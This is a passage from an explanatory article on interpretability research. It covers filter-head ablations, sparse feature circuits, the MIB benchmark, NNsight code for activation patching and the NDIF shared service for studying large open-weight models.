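The researchers used ablation to measure how much the model depends on these heads. They took prompts that the model had answered correctly and blocked the selected heads from bringing information from the list to the last token.

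| Task | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose it from lettered options | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The last two tasks evidently rely on other mechanisms. Heads that carry function vectors also play a different role, since moving their queries succeeded in only 0.2% of cases. However, earlier work had selected those heads for their outputs.

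When the question comes before the list, moving the filter heads' queries into the prompt has almost no effect. With this order, the model can judge each item as it reads it and store the result at that item. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the items' hidden states with states from prompts that asked for other things, so that only one item carried the signal for a match. They also replaced the early to middle layer states at the end of the prompt with states from a prompt that asked a different question. The model then chose the marked item, even though it satisfied neither that question nor the original one. The filter heads are therefore one of at least two ways the model searches a list.

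Bau lists two manuscripts from 2026, both still under review, that extend this work to models that process images. One is about how these models connect objects with places, and the other is about "gaze heads".

### Replacing neurons with sparse features

The experiments so far began with a hypothesis and used prompts designed to test it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted to find mechanisms that nobody had anticipated. To do that, a person must be able to interpret a circuit's parts without knowing their role in advance. The researchers considered attention heads and neurons unsuitable because they are often polysemantic.

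They used features from sparse autoencoders instead. An autoencoder of this kind approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of learned directions $v_i$:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the remaining error. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one input. In an invented example with $b = 0$, suppose the feature for plural subjects is $(1, 0)$ and the one for relative clauses is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(2.6, 0.9)$ is then twice the first feature plus the second, with an error of $(0, 0.1)$.

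Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on each layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as an activation has numbers. The autoencoders failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variation in the activations. The researchers kept these errors in the circuit as separate parts, so that what the features leave unexplained stays visible.

Changing every feature in turn would take too many runs, so they estimated the effects from gradients. Let $m$ measure the model's preference between two answers, such as "is" and "are". The effect of changing a feature's strength from $a$ to $a'$ is approximately its slope multiplied by the change:

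$$\text{IE} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all features at once. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the feature's two values. For example, if $m = a^2$ and the feature drops from 2 to 0, the true effect is −4, but the slope at 2 is 4, so the estimate is −8. A more accurate version, called integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two values. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues used, the estimate in this example is −3.6.

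They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. The model has to prefer "do" after "The athletes that the manager likes" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because one error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron can. Without the errors in the hidden states, the circuits performed much worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues, however, that circuits made of neurons can be small too.

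The circuits can also be hard to interpret in full. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, the researchers annotated a circuit with 86 parts. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause boundary and help carry the subject's number to the verb. But the circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's behaviour on this task.

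### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Features that people can read make it possible to correct a model without data that reveals the fault. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. Their correction method, SHIFT, works as follows:

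1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's answers on its training data.
2. Look at texts that activate each feature, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including those that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the share of answers that followed the training data's link between gender and profession, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

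| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers could not interpret enough neurons to choose among them by hand, so they selected the 55 neurons using the balanced data. Even with this advantage, removing neurons worked much less well. However, gender is easy for a person to recognise and 67 features are few enough to inspect, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would detect a subtler fault in a larger model. The team also generated thousands of circuits automatically, but left evaluating them as an open problem.

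### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these studies chose its own tasks and measures, which makes the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include Bau, proposed a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are choosing the right name in sentences such as the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for single variables.

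In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. Let $m$ be the difference in raw scores between the right answers to the two prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

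where $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. Two scores then summarise faithfulness over all circuit sizes $k$, written as shares of the model's connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly, and CMD is higher when their behaviour departs further from the full model's. If a method's circuits favour the right answer 1.3 times as strongly as the model does at every size, because they leave out components that work against that answer, the method's CPR is 1.3 and its CMD is 0.3. A perfect copy of the model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so the method scores better than the copy on CPR but worse on CMD.

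The table gives some CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues, where lower is better.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
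| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Integrated gradients applied to connections did best on average over both scores. Surprisingly, they often beat the exact patching they approximate. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together, but the gradient methods share this weakness. Selecting whole components worked poorly, partly because including a component also includes all its outgoing connections.

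The second track asks where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 that it may represent when adding 17 + 25. A contestant names a place in the model and a way of dividing the activation there into features. The benchmark then copies the values of the proposed features from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, into a run on 17 + 25. If the features represent only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

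The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from examples of the variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain numbers in the activation. This result counts against the idea that sparse features are the natural units in which models represent such variables. It applies to the published autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues used for Gemma and Llama, and others might do better. It is also compatible with the experiment on the profession classifier, because distributed alignment search needs a variable to look for, whereas the researchers who corrected the classifier used features they could recognise without specifying one.

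Entries to a later competition that used the benchmark improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track. One combined the rankings of several methods and raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 2.30 for exact patching. On average, that team's circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did, so a high CPR is weak evidence that a circuit explains the model's normal behaviour.

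Another team left out connections whose effect changed direction from one sample of prompts to the next. This method got some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than the simple gradient estimate's 0.09. Only one team entered the track for variables. According to Arad and colleagues, its non-linear ways of dividing up activations brought significant gains. More flexible divisions can also fit accidental patterns more easily, so the benchmark's hidden test prompts are especially important for such methods.

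## Writing an experiment on model internals in NNsight

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers read an activation, change it, and record what the model does next. NNsight, the group's Python library, lets them write these steps in a few lines of code. It works with any model in PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build neural networks.

### Opening a trace

The code below runs GPT-2 on a prompt, saves the hidden states after one layer and ablates the MLP in a later one. It uses the names from version 0.8.4, the latest release (November 2026).

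```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

text = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(text):
    state = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
    model.transformer.h[8].mlp.output[:] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(state.shape)
print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

The indented lines form the trace and take effect while the model processes the prompt. Python counts from zero, so `h[6]` is the seventh layer. The assignment `[:] = 0` sets every number in the MLP's output to zero, and the later layers continue from the altered state. Calling `.save()` keeps a value for use after the trace. The saved state has the shape 1 × 10 × 768, for one prompt, ten tokens (GPT-2 splits the eight words into ten) and 768 numbers per token. The last line prints the token with the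 highest score after "of".

To run a trace on a model too large for their own computer, a researcher adds the argument `remote=True` and supplies a key for the NDIF service. The package page for this version, NDIF's *nnsight*, shows that the code inside the trace follows the same pattern. The researcher must change the layer names, though, because NNsight keeps each model's own. GPT-2's layers are in `transformer.h`, and Llama's are in `model.layers`.

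### Turning "truth" into "lie"

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the library with three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model normally continues with "truth", but with the three neurons strongly activated it continues with "lie". In the current interface, their example looks like this:

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
down = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
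neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

`down_proj` is the last weight matrix in Llama's MLP, so its input is the vector of the layer's neurons. The index `-1` selects the last token, and the code sets only the three neurons at that token to 10.

Without NNsight, a researcher would use a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen component runs:

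```python
def activate(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

hook = down.register_forward_pre_hook(activate)
out = model(**tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt"))
hook.remove()
```

By the paper's count, the hook takes six lines and NNsight takes three, but two of the six only prepare the prompt and run the model. More importantly, the hook separates the change from the code that runs the model. An experiment on several layers needs a hook for each, and the hook functions have to pass values to one another through shared variables. If the researcher forgets to remove a hook, it alters every later run.

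The example demonstrates the syntax and is not evidence of what these neurons do in general. To claim that they reverse meaning, a researcher would have to test other prompts and check whether setting three random neurons to 10 has a similar effect.

### The intervention graph

In the design the group presented at ICLR 2025, each operation inside a trace block added a step to a graph, which the library executed after the block ended.

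Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start from the model's own computation graph, $C = (V, A, E)$. The nodes in $V$ are values, such as hidden states. Those in $A$ are operations, which here correspond to PyTorch components, and each edge in $E$ connects a value with an operation. A researcher's edit is a second, smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$, and two sets of edges attach it to the model:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

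Getters, the edges in $\mathcal{G}$, carry values from the model into the edit, and setters, the edges in $\mathcal{S}$, carry values back. In the example above, a getter takes the neurons' activations, the edit writes 10 into three of them, and a setter passes the result to `down_proj`. The intervention graph is the union of all such edits.

A researcher cannot use the hidden state after layer 10 to change the input of layer 5, because the model must run layer 5 before it can compute that state. To prevent such cycles, for every pair of a getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and a setter $(v'_k, a_l)$, the paper forbids any path forward along the edges from $a_l$ to $v_i$ or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. In this example, $a_l$ is layer 5 and $v_i$ is the state after layer 10, so the layers between them form a forbidden path.

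This condition would be too strict if it applied to all the edits in a trace at once. It would rule out zeroing the output of layer 0 and saving the state after layer 6, which is harmless and NNsight allows. A cycle arises only if the value the researcher writes also depends on the value read.

One advantage of a graph over a collection of hooks is that the library can save it as a JSON text file and send it to another machine. Another research group can rerun the experiment without copying the setup of the machine that hosts the model. The developers wrapped all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental tensor operations so that ordinary-looking code would build the graph. PyTorch could also use placeholders to check the shapes of the values, which catches many mistakes before the model runs.

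The disadvantage is that no real values exist while Python is building the graph, so an ordinary `if` statement that depends on an activation has no number to test.

### From a graph to a waiting thread

The package page for version 0.6.2, also titled *nnsight*, describes a different mechanism:

1. NNsight captures the code inside the trace and leaves the block without running it there.
2. It runs the captured code in a worker thread, a separate sequence of instructions that takes turns with the model.
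3. When the code asks for a component's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it.
4. A PyTorch hook passes the real value to the thread, and the model later continues with any changes that the code has made.

NNsight still depends on hooks, but the researcher no longer writes them. Because the researcher's code receives real values, it can use ordinary Python. For instance, it can use an `if` statement to halve only unusually long hidden states, or a list to collect one value from each step of text generation. Ordinary hooks reach only a component's inputs and outputs, but NNsight's `.source` attribute also gives access to operations inside the component, such as the calculation of attention weights.

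In exchange, the code has to read values in the order the model computes them. Once the model has reached layer 5, the code can no longer read the output of layer 2. The graph didn't need this rule, because two reads that don't affect each other can't form a cycle in either order. The rule doesn't exclude any experiments, since a researcher can read layer 2 first and keep the value in a variable. Neither design can use a later layer's value to change an earlier layer in the same run.

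Applying a component out of order is still possible. For the logit lens, a researcher decodes an intermediate hidden state by passing it through the final normalisation and output layers:

```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    h = model.transformer.h[6].output
    scores = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h)).save()
```

This code calls the last two components itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to reach them.

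For activation patching, a researcher can group two traces in a session and use a value from the first in the second:

```python
with model.session():
    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
        rome = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -6].save()
    with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
        model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -6] = rome
        logits = model.output.logits.save()
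```

Both prompts end with the same five tokens, so `-6` selects the last token of each landmark's name, however many tokens the name has.

A trace can also stop the model early. If an experiment needs only the state after `h[5]` of GPT-2, calling `tracer.stop()` there skips the last six of its 12 layers, which should save about half the time. According to NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, early stopping often makes such experiments two to five times faster.

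### Common errors

The table lists mistakes that are easy to make with version 0.6, and how they show.

| Mistake | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out `.save()` | Python discards the value when the trace ends | Save the value inside the trace |
| Reading layer 5 before layer 2 | `OutOfOrderError` | Read the layers in the model's order |
| Placing code after an unbounded loop over generated tokens | The code never runs, and using its results raises a `NameError` | Move the code to a separate `invoke` block |
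| Giving `generate()` a prompt and then opening several `invoke` blocks | `ValueError` | Give the prompt to the first `invoke` block |
| Opening a trace without any prompt | `ValueError` | Supply a prompt to the trace or to an `invoke` block |

An `invoke` block holds the code for one part of a batch, usually one prompt, so that several prompts can share a run of the model.

NDIF describes the ordering mistake in one passage as a deadlock, in which the thread waits forever for a value that has already passed, while its troubleshooting table lists the error message. The ordering rule also applies within a layer, where attention comes first, then the MLP, then the layer's output.

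This mistake is easy to overlook when working with gradients, which Marks and colleagues used to find circuits. The code has to read an earlier layer's activation before the output, during the forward pass, and get that activation's gradient later. Reading the layer after the output may seem natural because the model computes gradients backwards, from the output to the earlier layers.

The loop error arises because `tracer.iter[:]` has no fixed end. After the last token, the thread keeps waiting for another, and Python never reaches the lines below the loop. NDIF now recommends setting a limit:

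```python
import nnsight

with model.generate("The Louvre is a", max_new_tokens=4) as tracer:
    chosen = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:4]:
        chosen.append(model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax())
    count = nnsight.save(len(chosen))
```

With `[:]` in place of `[:4]`, the line that counts the tokens would never run.

Code written for an older version of NNsight can run without an error and still give the wrong result. In the examples for version 0.6, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple whose first item contains the hidden states, so the code uses `output[0]`. In version 0.8, the layer returns the hidden states directly, and `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. An old line meant to zero a layer for every prompt could therefore zero it for only the first. Printing the shape of a saved value before a long experiment would reveal the problem.

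The interface has changed in other ways too. In the early version on PyPI's *nnsight* page, researchers placed an `invoke` block inside a `generate` block even for a single prompt and read the results through `.value`. Published code may need the version of the library it was written for.

### Choosing a local library

Bau released an earlier library, baukit, in 2022. It records and edits activations on the researcher's own machine, but has no equivalent of NNsight's intervention graph, which lets researchers send an experiment to run elsewhere. Pyvene, a library from another group, lets researchers describe an intervention as a configuration, works at a higher level than NNsight, and can run on top of it. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda helped create, originally converted language models into a standard form in which corresponding parts had the same names.

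Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the four libraries on a machine with four H100 graphics cards. They measured how long each took to load a model and to patch activations for 32 sentences like the one about John and Mary. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Gemma-7B | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
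|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 6.11 | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 6.26 | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 21.56 | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.53 | 6.35 | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it converted the weights. It also took almost three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL, but was slightly faster than the others on the two larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers working on their own hardware should choose a library by its features and ease of use, which is reasonable because most of the differences are small.

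The paper's comparison of features is now out of date. It describes TransformerLens as limited to transformer language models, but the TransformerLens developers say version 3.0 works directly on the original Hugging Face models through adapters for 48 architectures, including Mamba and LLaVA, which also processes images. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* marks the older converted-model system as deprecated, so the loading times in the table may no longer apply.

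TransformerLens remains convenient for running the same experiment on many model families, because it gives their components the same names. NNsight users can get consistent names from an extension called nnterp. NNsight is the more general choice for unusual architectures, since it accepts any PyTorch network, even a two-layer one that a researcher has just written.

Speed matters more when an experiment generates a lot of text. The 2025 paper listed vLLM, a widely used system for running language models quickly, among those that give users no access to a model's internals. NNsight has since added a wrapper for vLLM that lets researchers read and change activations as it generates text.

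A competing tool, vLLM-Lens, also adds this access to vLLM. Its developers report in *vllm lens* that in their own tests it ran 8 to 44 times as fast as existing alternatives on a single graphics card, though they expected a planned version of NNsight to close the gap. They also say vLLM-Lens is less flexible than NNsight without further programming, so it may be better suited to running a settled experiment at scale than to designing one.

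## Running large models for many researchers: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Adding `remote=True` to an NNsight trace sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service that Bau directs. NDIF keeps open-weight models loaded on graphics cards (GPUs) at a supercomputing centre and runs many researchers' experiments on shared copies. Its builders argue that most interpretability research covers models much weaker than the best available, partly because few groups have the money or engineers to run the stronger ones.

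### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues based this argument on a survey. They started with the 411 works in the bibliography of a 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed works from before 2019, works without experiments on models, and works that studied only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. This left 184 papers.

For each paper, the researchers recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Most scores came from two public leaderboards. A few models, mostly relatives of the older text model BERT, were on neither, so the researchers estimated those scores from models of similar size.

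In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%. In 2019–2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey is good evidence that a gap exists, but weak on what causes it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that engineering and infrastructure may contribute. Some researchers also choose small models because experiments on them are quick and easy to repeat, and some papers from early 2023 must have begun before better open models came out.

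The 40% line is also out of date. Llama 3.1 8B scores well above it and fits on one GPU, so the share of papers studying models below the line could fall even if nobody gained access to a larger model. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, still uses the same 184 papers to support its claim of a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier systems.

Large models need a lot of GPU memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB, which requires at least 11 of these GPUs, and a typical machine has eight. A researcher then has to split the model across machines and adapt the experiment to the split. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that well-equipped labs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that the difficulty rises sharply beyond that.

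### The 2024 award and the computing partner

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for NDIF. Bau is the principal investigator. His four co-investigators are his colleagues Byron Wallace, Arjun Guha, Jonathan Bell, and Carla Brodley, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. NDIF also lists an 11-member external advisory board, an outreach manager, and three software engineers led by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman. A network of 63 universities and colleges helps with training.

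NSF has committed the money in stages. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a third-party record of the award, the sum obligated had risen from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643 by August 2025. The agreement runs from May 2024 through April 2028. US agencies often fund long projects in instalments, so the difference between $6.2 million and $9 million does not by itself suggest a cut.

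The hardware is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). In 2024, NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* named DeltaAI, a cluster about to open, as the project's machine. NDIF's *The Fabric* now names Delta, another NCSA system. NSF funds both machines separately from the grant to Northeastern, and NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports an additional $9.8 million for them, so the Northeastern grant probably understates the full cost of the service.

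According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, in June 2026 the service used one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and an A40 has 48 GB, so the large machine has 1,128 GB and each smaller one has 192 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### The path of a request

Suppose a researcher wants to ablate one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 405B from a laptop. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the request goes through these steps:

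1. The laptop downloads the model's configuration but not its weights. NNsight uses it to build an empty copy with the right layer names and shapes, so that the researcher's code can refer to them.
2. NNsight converts the experiment into JSON text and sends it to NDIF's web front end.
3. The front end stores the request and places it in a queue. A routing service then passes it to the loaded copy of the chosen model.
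4. That copy consists of several shards, each of which holds a slice of the weights on its own GPUs. The head shard receives the experiment and distributes it to the others, and none of them starts until all have it.
5. The shards run the model together. Where the experiment reads or changes an activation that is spread over several shards, NDIF assembles the complete activation, applies the researcher's code and divides the result again.
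6. The head shard puts the saved values in a result store and notifies the laptop, which downloads them.

The fifth step is necessary because many experiments need the whole activation. For example, suppose a hidden state has eight numbers and each of four shards holds two. To subtract the average of all eight from each number, a shard needs the six numbers it doesn't have. NDIF assembles the state first, so the researcher can use the same code as on a single GPU.

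A session sends all its traces to the server in one request, rather than one request per trace, and values passed between traces stay on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also give code for training a small low-rank adaptor on Llama 3.1 70B this way. NDIF creates the adaptor's weights on the server and returns only the trained weights to the researcher.

### How users share one copy of a model

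NDIF loads a model once and lets many people use it, which its builders call co-tenancy. In the version they tested, requests ran one after another. An intervention affects only the run it belongs to, so the next user starts with the original model. Users also cannot change the shared weights, because their code works with copies of the parameters. Some companies require researchers to accept a licence before downloading a model from Hugging Face. NDIF relies on the same permission, because NNsight has to fetch the model's configuration from there.

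The disadvantage of a queue is waiting time. If $N$ requests arrive together and each takes $t$ seconds, the last one finishes after $Nt$ seconds and the average one after

$$\frac{t + 2t + \dots + Nt}{N} = \frac{(N+1)\,t}{2}$$

If 100 requests of half a second each arrive together and run one at a time, the average wait is about 25 seconds. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF with 1 to 100 simulated users of Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. Each simulated request only saved the output of one layer for a short prompt. Real experiments can take much longer, and one long training job could delay many short requests.

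NDIF plans to address this by combining requests. If one researcher submits two prompts and another submits three, NDIF could process all five in a single run and give each researcher's code access only to its own rows of the activations.

Anthropic's internal system, Garcon, also lets researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster, but it runs whatever code they write. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe for several users to share a model this way, so each Garcon user needs a separate copy. NDIF's original design avoided this problem because users sent a graph of operations instead of arbitrary code.

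That argument no longer fully applies to NNsight. In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced that version 0.5 added the "ability to run any code within NNsight's tracing context". A shared service that accepts such code needs another form of protection, such as an isolated process for each user.

### Speed compared with a dedicated machine

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested how NDIF affects speed by patching activations for a batch of 32 sentences in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the experiment directly on a machine with four H100 GPUs and then through NDIF on the same kind of hardware. The table gives average times in seconds. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the number of batches at which the two approaches take equally long.

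| Parameters | Setup, dedicated machine | Patching, dedicated machine | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.9 batches |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.5 batches |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 4.1 batches |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 16.3 batches |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 28.8 batches |
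| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27.4 batches |

With $S$ for setup time and $P$ for patching time, the break-even number is

$$n = \frac{S_{\text{dedicated}} - S_{\text{NDIF}}}{P_{\text{NDIF}} - P_{\text{dedicated}}}$$

The paper reports that remote runs were faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but this is true only if the time to load the model is included. Patching alone was slower through NDIF at every size, because the request and the results have to cross the network. With loading time included, NDIF was already slightly faster for a single batch at 1.3 billion parameters.

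For the 66-billion-parameter model, the dedicated machine would overtake NDIF at the 28th batch. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-70B, which took 43.6 seconds to load on the dedicated machine, the same calculation puts the crossover at about 114 batches. NDIF is therefore most useful for short experiments, where a researcher tries an idea, looks at the result and changes the code. A group that already has four H100 cards would finish a long run sooner on its own machine, but most groups don't have that hardware. These figures leave out the time jobs spend in a queue on either system.

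### Petals and other ways to share a model

Petals, an open-source system from 2023, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, each of which runs some of the layers. A researcher can intervene between layers, but the intervention runs on the researcher's own machine, so Petals has to send the hidden states there and wait for the altered version before continuing.

Suppose a model has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, and the experiment uses 32 prompts of 15 tokens. The states after one layer contain about 3.9 million numbers, or 7.9 MB at two bytes each. Sending them out and back takes about 0.26 seconds at 60 MB per second, the network speed in the builders' test. Patching each of the 80 layers in turn would add 21 seconds of transfer time. With NDIF, the code runs next to the model and can return one number per prompt, such as a logit difference.

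To compare NDIF with Petals, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of both on a server with one GPU. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals normally runs across volunteers' computers, and the test didn't include the delays between them, so Petals might do worse in normal use.

| System | Where the researcher's code runs | Can users share a loaded model? | Main drawback |
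|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster | On the reserved machines | No | Each user has to load and manage the model |
| Petals | On the researcher's machine | Yes | Hidden states cross the network for every intervention |
| Garcon | On Anthropic's cluster | No | Each user needs a separate copy |
| NDIF | On the cluster that holds the model | Yes | Users wait for one another |

### Models, users and published work in 2026

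In June 2026 NDIF listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", presumably available after a wait. Memory limits may explain the difference, since the large machine cannot hold both warm models at once when Llama 405B is stored at two bytes per parameter (810 GB) and DeepSeek R1 at one byte (671 GB).

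NDIF has been trying to offer more models. In December 2024 it announced that it was recruiting testers for Llama 405B, and in autumn 2025 it ran a pilot for loading other models on request, with the eventual aim of letting users deploy any model from Hugging Face. The selection also included the language model gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, according to NDIF's April 2026 test page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

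In May 2026 NRP's *Available Models* listed two larger open-weight models under evaluation on a computing platform for academic users. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and a Kimi model has a trillion, about one and a half times as many as DeepSeek R1. Even at one byte per parameter, the Kimi model would fill 1,000 GB of memory on NDIF's largest machine and leave little room for activations.

The models' age may matter more than their size. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Other academic services have updated their models faster. Jetstream, a research cloud, removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and added Gemma 4 31B in October, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. One advantage of older models is that interpretability researchers can compare new results with earlier studies of the same model.

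Access to NDIF is free, but its statements about who qualifies don't quite agree. *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded hardware to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the models as "open for public use". A researcher abroad without a US collaborator would need to check eligibility before planning a study around the service. NNsight is available worldwide and runs on any group's own hardware.

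Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to run experiments from a browser, without writing code, using a public beta called Workbench. In a Bau Lab course, students use its logit lens to reproduce published results. They also have to design experiments that would rule out other explanations, such as an artefact of how the model splits words into tokens.

It is hard to tell how much published research has depended on the shared hardware. In April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers as research using the service. In June it counted more than 110, but that figure includes papers that used NNsight, and their experiments may have run entirely on the researchers' own machines.

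The *NDIF* abstract mentions work on multilingual concepts, sentence processing and theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. The theory-of-mind work is probably the lookback study by Prakash and colleagues, who tested a 70-billion-parameter model and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Few university groups could have run the larger model on their own hardware. Testing it is a good example of what the service adds, because a mechanism found in models of several sizes is less likely to be a peculiarity of one of them.

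Shared hardware can also make a study easier to repeat. In July 2025 NDIF published a notebook that takes readers through the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a paper by Róbert Csordás and colleagues. Readers can rerun the analysis without finding a machine large enough for the model.

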